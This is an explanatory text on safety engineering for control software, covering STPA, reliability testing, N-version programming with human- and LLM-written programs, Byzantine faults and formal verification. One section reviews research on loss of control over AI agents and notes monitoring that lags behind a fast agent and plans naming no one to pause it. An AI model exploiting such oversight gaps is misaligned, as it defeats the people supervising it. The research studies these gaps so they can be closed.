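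The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 is probably an example. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could cut the engines. Engineers knew that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could produce a brief false signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software met those requirements, but it stored the false signal and treated it as a touchdown when it began checking for one at about 40 metres. Investigators could only call this the most probable cause because the lander sent back no data during its descent.

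Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. Third, they ask whether harm could result if a controller fails to give a command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for possible causes of each unsafe case.

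For the village tank, the losses are a flooded site and a village without water, and the controller has two commands, "open" and "close". Suppose the valve also has a switch that reports when it is fully open or fully shut. Faulty feedback could lead to each unsafe command:

| Unsafe command | Feedback that could lead to it |
|---|---|
| No "open" when the tank is low | The float sticks at a high level while the tank drains |
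| No "close" when the tank is full | The float sticks at a low level while the tank fills |
| "Open" when the tank is nearly full | A new sensor measures the gap below the rim, and the code reads a small gap as shallow water |
| "Close" when the tank is nearly empty | The same sensor reports a large gap, and the code reads it as deep water |
| "Open" too late | Readings arrive late while the village draws heavily |
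| "Close" too late | Readings arrive late while the tank fills quickly |
| "Open" ends too soon | The switch reports "fully open" when the valve is half open |
| "Close" ends too soon | The switch reports "fully shut" while grit holds the valve ajar |

Late readings can make a tank overflow even when no part is broken. Suppose a tank is 300 centimetres deep, the water rises 2 centimetres a minute, and a radio link delivers each reading 20 minutes late. With the shut-off level at 240 centimetres, the water reaches 280 before the controller reacts. If the operator raises the shut-off level to 270, the water would reach 310 and overflow. The overflow requires both the delay and the new setting.

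Analysts also have to check what state the controller has recorded for the process. Suppose the program sends "close" only when its memory lists the valve as open, and that this memory resets to "shut" after a power cut. If the power fails during filling, the motor stops with the valve open. When the power returns, the controller reads the level correctly but doesn't send "close", because its memory lists the valve as shut. A designer who finds this flaw on paper can make the program read the valve's switch whenever it starts.

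An analyst using STPA would not necessarily find the one-byte bug, but would be led to ask whether the controller could mistake a high level for a low one, and then to require that the program store every level up to the rim correctly. Someone would still have to check the code. The analysis also has to cover jammed valves and burnt-out motors, because a valve can stay open even when the controller correctly sends "close".

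The same table covers tampering, because a falsified reading of 200 has the same effect as a stuck float. The table doesn't show which failure an intruder would cause, or whether they would cause two at once.

### STPA and older methods

A fault tree, one of the older methods, starts from the accident and works down through the failures that could produce it. For example, the tank might overflow only if both the main float and the backup float fail. If engineers know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often to expect the accident. STPA doesn't provide such a calculation. But an analyst who lists only failures is likely to overlook the controller with the wrong memory, because it has no broken part and no failure rate. A careful analyst could still include it in a fault tree.

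Researchers have run a few direct comparisons. In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart reported an experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component can fail and what follows. The systems were a train door, anti-lock brakes and a device that prevents aircraft collisions. STPA produced more of the software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also develop software for STPA. Students may not use fault trees as well as experienced engineers do.

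In 2019, Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and found broadly similar results. One car system and one small experiment are too little evidence to decide which method is better. Both studies also counted what analysts wrote down, but a longer list is useful only if it contains the scenario that would otherwise have caused an accident. Neither study followed a system into service to check whether it did.

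### Loss of control over AI systems

Since 2025, researchers have applied Leveson's ideas to AI systems that people might become unable to direct or stop. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examine how the properties of AI could cause each part of a simple control loop to fail. They cover the controller's decision rules, its process model, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays. From this they produce a set of prompts for safety staff and try them out on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats.

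They say the framework covers only one simple kind of system in operation and does not fully deal with groups of AI agents or systems that modify themselves. It also does not address how to give an AI the right goals, and they leave open whether it can be used for AI more capable than people.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a more specific case, an AI agent that writes and changes software inside the company that developed it. They combined published safety policies, laws and research into a description of a typical company, then analyzed it using STPA and two related methods. One of the related methods checks whether a plan names someone responsible for each safety task and gives them feedback. The other examines how ordinary variations in daily work can weaken safeguards.

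The researchers found about 50 gaps in the published plans. Four tasks, including reporting incidents and deciding to pause or restrict the system, had no named person responsible. The plans specified who could widen the agent's use but not who could narrow it. The researchers point out that companies may have filled these gaps internally without publishing the details, so the finding concerns what outsiders can verify.

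The monitoring described can lag 30 minutes behind an agent that acts much faster than that, so a correct decision to intervene can come too late, as with the tank's radio link.

Carlucci and colleagues did not use fault trees or FMEA because these methods focus on component failures. This is reasonable, but they did not run the older methods on the same case to see what they would miss. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw the system differently and find other hazards. The number 50 therefore depends partly on how finely they divided the plans.

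Carlucci and colleagues don't give probabilities for their scenarios, so their list doesn't distinguish one that might occur every week from one that might never occur. They explain that nobody has an established way to break loss of control into steps with measurable rates, that there has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a probability, and that tests of how AI models tend to behave are too immature to fill the gap. For a simpler failure, such as the tank's float sticking, the owner could count how often it happens.

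## Testing and duplicated software: what the mathematics and experiments show

Counting failures works for a float that sticks every few weeks, but it works badly for failures that should almost never happen. The FAA requires failures of critical airliner systems to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer could try to show that its software meets this standard by running it for a long time without a failure, or by combining several separately written programs so that the others outvote a program that makes an error.

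### How long a test has to last

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). To rule out a failure rate of *λ*, a tester needs a run so long that a program that bad would rarely get through it. If the tester accepts a probability *α* of being fooled, then e^(−*λt*) = *α*, so

*t* = −ln(*α*) / *λ*

To show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, a test must run for about 4.6 billion hours, or some 525,000 years, without a failure, since −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. For 95% confidence, the test must run for 3 billion hours. If the system fails once during the test, 99% confidence requires 6.6 billion hours.

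The formula can also show which failure rates a clean record rules out. General Electric's alarm software ran for three million hours before the 2003 blackout without triggering its timing error. At 99% confidence, that record rules out only rates worse than about one failure in 650,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred control rooms running the program around the clock would average one failure about every nine months.

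Software does not wear out, but it can still be modelled as failing at a constant rate. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The program gives a right or wrong answer to each input, but which inputs arrive from the outside world is a matter of chance. If each input has a probability *p* of causing a failure and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the probability of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to 1 − e^(−*Ktp*). If *p* changed during a flight, the tester would need even more data.

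Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut the time to about 52 years, though Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten. Cheap computing has weakened that objection, since a million simulated aircraft could log 4.6 billion hours in just over six months. But the simulator would have to produce rare events as often as the real world does, including ones its designers have never thought of. Two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart made the Qantas A330 pitch down, and nobody at Airbus would have known to simulate them. Each answer also has to be checked, and a checking program can have errors of its own.

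Engineers normally fix bugs during testing, so the program should fail less often as testing continues. Reliability growth models try to predict the final failure rate from the pace of that improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

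Testing is far more practical for a system that rarely has to act. Showing with 99% confidence that a protective system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. At ten minutes each, these tests take 32 days.

All these figures assume that the tests resemble actual use. A thousand eight-hour runs of the Patriot's software would have produced an excellent record but missed the clock error that mattered after 100 hours. The figures also apply to only one version of a program. After an update, the hours on the old version are strictly evidence about a different program, so the count starts again. An engineer can argue that a small change leaves most of the record valid, but that argument needs its own support, because even a small change, such as the Patriot's improved time conversion, can contribute to a failure.

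Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure such low failure rates by experiment, and that disasters would become more frequent without major changes in design methods. Their mathematics still holds, but their forecast has not come true for airliners, whose fatal accident rate has fallen since 1993 while their software has grown. A program may well be reliable enough even if nobody could have shown this beforehand.

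Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered testing, growth models, calculations from a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice, and found that even all of these combined could not justify the most extreme claims for complex software. They also showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is one half.

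### Road vehicles

Matching human drivers is a much lower standard than that for airliners. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse than a human driver takes 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before the cars went on sale.

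Robotaxis have since driven many of those miles with paying passengers. Waymo had counted 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance at the human rate. A count of zero, one or two deaths is therefore very weak evidence of how safe a fleet is, especially since someone else's car can hit a robotaxi that is standing still.

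Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is better. A 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, reported 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The margin of error was wide, and the company was judging its own product, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Kalra and Paddock were right about what developers could show before deployment, but a large fleet can supply much of the missing evidence afterwards.

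Waymo's miles mostly come from a few cities with mild weather, and the company changed its software many times while the cars drove them. Adding the miles together assumes that no update made the cars much worse. The total is also weak evidence about driving in snow, just as Patriot's short runs were weak evidence about how it would perform after 100 hours of continuous operation.

### What earlier evidence can add

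One objection to the 525,000-year figure is that developers don't start from ignorance. An experienced team building its tenth flight controller has good reason to expect a reliable program. Engineers can include that expectation in the calculation with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

How much a reliability claim counts depends on the doubt that remains about it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes a claim about a failure probability and states a degree of confidence in it. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a shutdown program fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. In the worst case, the program always fails if the claim is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about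 1 in 100, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

Adding 1,000 clean tests helps enormously, because a program that always fails can't pass even one. The worst remaining possibility is a program that fails about once in 1,000 demands, which has a 37% chance of passing them all. Under Bayes's rule, the overall probability of failure is then at most about 1.4 in 100,000. The tests alone, at 99% confidence, would support only 1 in 217. (The comparison is rough, since the first figure is an average over what the expert believes and the second is a limit.)

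The same calculation is discouraging for aircraft. After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a program that fails about once in 10,000 hours. To keep its contribution to the expected failure rate below one in a billion hours, the expert's doubt before testing must have been smaller than about 1 in 37,000, and few people can claim to be that sure of anything they have written.

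The earlier evidence would therefore have to bear directly on failure rates. A long service record of closely similar programs from the same team would qualify if someone recorded their failures. So would a proof that the code cannot break a particular rule, within the limits of the proof. A certificate that the team followed a respected development process is weaker evidence, unless someone has shown how often programs from that process fail. For the strictest targets, the argument is nearly circular, because very few earlier programs have run for billions of hours either.

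Standards bodies have mostly accepted this. The aviation software standard offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from measurements of the development process, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

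### Why separate programs might help

Identical backups failed together on Ariane 5 and in the British flight-planning system. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis had proposed N-version programming as a remedy for shared bugs. Several teams separately write their own versions of a program, the system runs every version on each input, and it uses the majority answer.

If the versions fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000, so *p* = 0.001. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3 in a million. Independence would therefore allow three ordinary programs to form a very reliable system without 525,000 years of testing.

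By the mid-1980s, designers were using pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long. On the railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red. Two programs were enough because each system could switch to a safe state when its programs disagreed.

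Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why the multiplication may fail even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program gets input *x* wrong. A single program's overall failure probability is the average of *θ* over all inputs, which we can call *p*. Two separately written programs both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so their joint failure probability is the average of *θ*². By the definition of variance,

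average of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*

If two program versions each fail on a random input with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability *p*². The actual probability is *p*² plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero when every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so joint failures are at least as common as independence predicts.

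Two kinds of input are enough to see the size of the effect. Let 99% of inputs be so easy that every program gets them right, and let each program have a 10% chance of failing on the other 1%:

| | If failures were independent | With 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1,000 per million | 1,000 per million |
| Two programs both fail | 1 per million | 100 per million |
| A vote of three goes wrong | 3 per million | 280 per million |

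Voting still cuts failures, but by a factor of about 3.6 instead of more than 300. If each program had a 60% chance of failing on the hard inputs, voting would slightly raise the failure rate on those inputs, to about 65%.

The model assumes that all teams find the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later dropped this assumption. If one team's methods lead to errors with large numbers and another's to errors with awkward timing, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Two such programs could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but only if real programmers differ enough in what they find hard.

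### The 1986 experiment and its critics

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the universities of Virginia and California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar points, check them against 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs, and a program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

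Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some shared errors were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. The shared failures occurred in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made errors that coincided with other people's.

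Avižienis and several of his former students objected strongly that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process on a very small problem, with too little testing and no proper rules for keeping the programmers apart. In their own experiment at UCLA, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance, so careful development seemed to prevent the problem.

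In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments. They conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The 200 tests were used only to select programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The programmers had also worked in isolation, some of them 3,000 miles apart.

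Their best argument is that the UCLA group reported faults, but only joint failures affect the result of a vote. Two programs with completely different faults can still fail on the same input, and the UCLA group did not test statistically whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ.

The critics were right about scale. The longest program had about 1,000 lines, whereas a real control system may have millions, and Knight and Leveson had said that their finding might not extend to other applications. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger study, in which NASA and four universities produced 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 inputs. This study is stronger evidence because it used development methods close to those the critics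 recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, the group included one of their critics and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Both experiments suggest that voting is still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million and a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. In the NASA study, voting reduced failures from about 6,000 per million to 200. Making a program perhaps 20 or 30 times more reliable may be worth the money, though the same money might improve reliability more if spent on better testing or proof. Few experiments have compared voting with these alternatives. Knight and Leveson cite one, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures, perhaps because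 the people who design tests overlook the same cases as the people who write programs.

No experiment of this kind could establish independence at the level aircraft need. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two of them fail independently, they will fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a laboratory could run them for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. Researchers can at most refute independence, and only for programs that fail fairly often.

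### Programs written by language models

N-version programming has remained rare because hiring three teams is expensive. AI models can now write dozens of versions in an afternoon. In the summer of 2026, two groups published experiments on whether these versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, which can write a program, run it and correct it (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They made 69 attempts using combinations of five tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

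Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several tools.

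Ron and colleagues found that a vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and they call their results the strongest evidence yet that the method is useful with AI agents. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and almost any two others would outvote it. Voting helped less with the other programs. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups of three, and when two members of a group shared the circle mistake, all 419 resulting failures usually remained. All 11 accepted programs from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, ran without a failure, so an engineer who had picked that tool would have had fewer failures with a single program than with the average group of three, though nobody could have known this before the test.

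The specification has also been public for 40 years, so the models may have seen solutions during training. This could have made the programs better, or more alike, than they would be on a new problem.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, so their results depend less on the difficulties of any one problem. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, using three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks and simulated votes among the rest. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. With either three or five programs, the improvement was about 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

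The choice of model mattered most. When all five versions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Yet single-model groups were more reliable than mixed ones, at 0.94, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic checks. Choosing a good model can therefore matter more than mixing several.

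Failures coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value. This is a problem for control systems, where extreme values can be dangerous, as the overflows in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 showed. Most of the 12 models were small or fairly old by mid-2026. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but the stronger models in the study tended to repeat their own mistakes across attempts.

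### One complex program and one simple one

Two programs can support a stronger claim if one of them is simple enough to be free of faults altogether. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby worked out the reasoning. Let program A be the full controller and program B a small backup that does nothing except shut the process down. Both can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B contains at least one fault, so

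probability that both fail ≤ probability that A fails × probability that B has a fault

Multiplying A's failure rate by the chance that B contains any fault avoids the problem that Eckhardt and Lee described, because whether B contains a fault is settled before any input arrives and doesn't depend on how hard the input is. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B contains any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million.

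*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates two kinds of probability. One describes how the system actually behaves, which nobody knows exactly. The other describes what an assessor can conclude from the evidence, and the assessor's doubts about A and B may be linked. For example, if both programs rest on the same misunderstanding of the plant, the estimates for both are too optimistic. The assessor also needs good grounds for believing that B is perfect. Testing can't provide them, for the same reason that it can't establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but a proof might if B is small enough.

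### When a faulty part sends conflicting values

Voting can also fail when every program is correct, because the voters all need the same inputs and a damaged part can give them different ones. For example, three computers might control the inlet valve of the village tank. Computer A reads the float and sends "high" or "low" to B and C as a voltage. If a loose connection leaves the voltage halfway between the "high" and "low" levels, B may read it as "high" and C as "low".

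B and C can tell each other what they received from A, but this doesn't help. B then has "high" from A and "low" from C's report of what A sent. It would have the same two values if A were working properly and C were faulty, and in that case it should act on "high". By the same reasoning, C should act on "low". One computer then commands the valve to close while the other commands it to open. A cleverer rule can't prevent this, because B can't distinguish the two situations.

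A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. A sends its reading to B, C and D, and each passes on what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three values:

- If A is faulty and sends "high" to B and C but "low" to D, all three end up with two "highs" and one "low", so they agree.
- If A is sound and sends "high" to everyone, but D is faulty and reports "low", B and C each have two "highs" and one "low". They agree on the correct value.

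In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease modelled faulty parts as traitorous generals who send different orders to different colleagues. They proved that a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants to survive *f* such faults, so one fault requires four participants and two require seven. The participants also need *f* + 1 rounds of messages, which may take too long for a fast controller.

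Faults like this also occur in real systems. In May 2008, engineers were preparing the space shuttle Discovery for launch when its four main computers began to disagree. At first one disagreed with the other three, and eventually all four disagreed with one another. Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, later found that the computers were sound and traced the problem to a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data, so one inexpensive part had disrupted all four.

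Lamport and his colleagues also showed that fewer participants are enough if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge. B could then prove to C what A had sent, and the others could detect a computer that signed two different values. This works well against a cracked diode, but an intruder who has stolen a computer's signing key can sign any message in its name, and one who has taken over two of four computers has exceeded the number of faults the system was built to survive. The rule also guarantees only that the sound computers agree, so if all four run the same program with the one-byte bug, they will agree that a full tank is empty.

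## Formal verification: what a proof covers and what it leaves out

Mathematical proof (formal verification) can sometimes establish that the simple backup program in Littlewood and Rushby's argument has no faults, which testing can't do. A computer usually checks every step of the proof, and the result holds for every input the proof's assumptions allow, however rare.

### A proof about the village tank

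To prove something about the village tank, an engineer needs a model of the process and a property. Suppose time passes in steps of one minute and the model makes three assumptions:

- While the valve is open, the level rises by at most 2 centimetres a minute.
- While the valve is shut, the level does not rise.
- At the start of each minute the controller reads the true level, and if it is 240 centimetres or more, the valve shuts at once.

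The property is "the level never passes the rim", which is at 300 centimetres. Nobody can check every future minute separately, so the engineer looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. "The level is at most 242" works:

1. The tank starts below 240, so the invariant is true at the start.
2. If a minute begins with the level below 240, the level rises by at most 2 and stays below 242.
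3. If a minute begins with the level between 240 and 242, the valve shuts and the level ends no higher than it began.

The invariant therefore holds after every minute, for any pattern of water use in the village, and the tank never overflows.

Now suppose a little grit keeps the shut valve from sealing, so that 0.1 centimetres a minute still gets in. Step 3 fails, because a level of 242 can become 242.1. No other proof would work either, because the conclusion is now false. If nobody draws any water, the level climbs from 242 to the rim in 9 hours 40 minutes. The controller's code hasn't changed, and the original reasoning is still correct for a valve that seals.

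Other changes leave the tank safe but make the proof harder. If the valve takes ten minutes to close, the level can pass 242. "The level is below the rim" is true but isn't an invariant, because a tank at 299 with its valve still closing would overflow. The engineer has to show that this never happens. One way is to count the water that can still flow in. Let *x* be the level and *r* the minutes the valve needs to finish closing, which is 10 while it is open. Then *x* + 2*r* never exceeds 262. While the valve is open, *x* is at most 242 and 2*r* is 20. While it closes, each minute adds at most 2 to *x* and takes 2 from 2*r*. A computer can check this easily, but finding the right invariant is often the hardest part of a proof.

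The proof also misses the one-byte bug. If the operator raises the shut-off level to 270, the original proof still works with 272 in place of 242, because the model uses ordinary numbers. But the controller stores the level in a byte, which rolls over after 255. To find that error, the engineer has to prove the property for the program itself, including the computer's arithmetic.

### seL4

The best-known proof about a whole program concerns the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which memory and devices other programs can use. Researchers in Australia completed the original proof in 2009. They wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to each request, then proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The proof rules out many common bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, for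 every possible sequence of requests.

Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so a compiler error can't undermine it. *It's Time* (2016) also lists proofs that the kernel keeps programs isolated from one another, and an analysis of the kernel's longest possible running times on one family of processors. That analysis matters for a controller that has to respond within milliseconds.

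*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and its proof about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the code took two person-years, proving it took 11, and the team spent another nine improving its tools. The verified kernel is still fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a standard message between programs, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

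*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, estimates the cost of verification at $350 per line, or about $3 million for 8,500 lines. Few companies would pay that for millions of lines, and the total would probably grow faster than the code, because the effort of a proof increases with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would need about 100 times the work, but only ten times if engineers can divide it into ten equal, separate parts. This is a strong reason to build systems from small components that seL4 isolates from one another.

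The seL4 proof covers only the kernel, not the software that runs on it. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex parts such as memory management are outside the kernel, so the proof does not cover them. A tank controller with the one-byte bug would still flood the site if it ran on seL4.

### Attackers inside a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether proofs like this stop real attackers. Its HACMS programme hired professional attackers to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software. For each attempt, the attackers had six weeks and all the documents and source code. Before the rebuild, they took over a small quadcopter in flight by sending it a command to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

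The researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They also proved that the software drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. After this, the attackers could not get in by radio.

A harder test followed, on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Each aircraft's mission computer ran seL4 with two compartments. One held the critical code, including communication with the ground, and the other held unverified software (a camera application on the quadcopter). The organisers gave the attackers full administrator control of the unverified compartment, as if they had already broken in. In six weeks, the attackers could not get out of it or disturb the flight of either aircraft.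 In one test, they destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but the aircraft flew on normally.

This test is stronger evidence than most security tests because the attackers knew the design and started inside the machine. Six weeks without a break-in would be weak evidence by itself, since another team might have succeeded. The isolation proof explains why these attackers failed, and the test supports the proof's assumptions about the real machine.

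Fisher and colleagues managed the programme and had an interest in its success, but they state its limits. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks, and the proofs could not stop an enemy from jamming the radio. An attacker with stolen credentials could still send valid commands. A false sensor reading like the one on the Lion Air jet could also pass every check on a message's format and origin. The programme's last phase partly addressed wrong commands by adding a geofence monitor, which keeps the helicopter inside a set area regardless of what the other software commands. The monitor is simple enough to prove correct.

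DARPA (2025) adds that the attack exercises found weaknesses that engineers could fix before deployment, so the proofs did not replace testing during development. The method also worked on other machines. *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that engineers put the kernel on a ground robot and a self-driving military truck.

### Testing software that someone has proved correct

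A verified system can still fail in use if its proof leaves out something important, and testers have looked for such failures. John Regehr and his colleagues tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. They built a tool called Csmith, which writes random C programs, then translated each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

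By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including every commercial one they tried. One of the 11 was CompCert, which the researcher Xavier Leroy had proved correct. Fisher and colleagues report that its 42,000 lines of code and proof took three person-years.

CompCert had bugs too. Six were in its front end, which prepares the source code before the proved part begins. One of these made the compiler treat −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two others came from the model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the 16-bit field for that number can't go below −32,768. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty code resulted.

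Csmith found no wrong translations in the proved part of CompCert in six years of processor time, although it found them in the same part of every other compiler it tested. The comparison is convincing because all the compilers underwent the same kind of test. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found much the same pattern in a different kind of program. A distributed system runs on several computers that keep copies of the same data and have to agree on changes. The researchers spent more than eight months examining three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

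| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Tools that check the proof | 3 | A tool reported success when the proving program had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A check in Chapar was always true, so it could never detect an error |

Several of these bugs could have been serious in a control system. Nine of the 11 in the connecting code could make a computer crash or hang. A user of Verdi could also exploit one of these nine to hide extra commands inside a single request, which could allow tampering. One crash came from code generated from the proof. The code ran out of memory when a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory limits.

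The proving program supplied with IronFleet crashed on starting because some of its files were incompatible. The tool that ran it misread the resulting messages and reported that the proof had succeeded, so it would have approved any program, even an obviously incorrect one. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that such tools be fail-safe, reporting failure whenever anything unexpected happens.

They found no errors in the protocols, the difficult rules the computers follow to reach agreement. This is good evidence that proof works, because four mature systems without proofs had 12 protocol bugs reported in a single year. An error can survive in a proved part only if a mistake in the code coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the tools, which is much less likely than a single mistake.

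The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 bugs they sampled from the four unproved systems. Most of the others were in storage and management tools. Proving the protocols alone would have prevented some of the hardest bugs to find, but would have left nearly all the others.

Fonseca and colleagues studied research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable proportions. IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs, saying they had never meant to promise the missing property. The dispute shows that even experts can read the same formal specification and expect different things from it.

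### Neural networks

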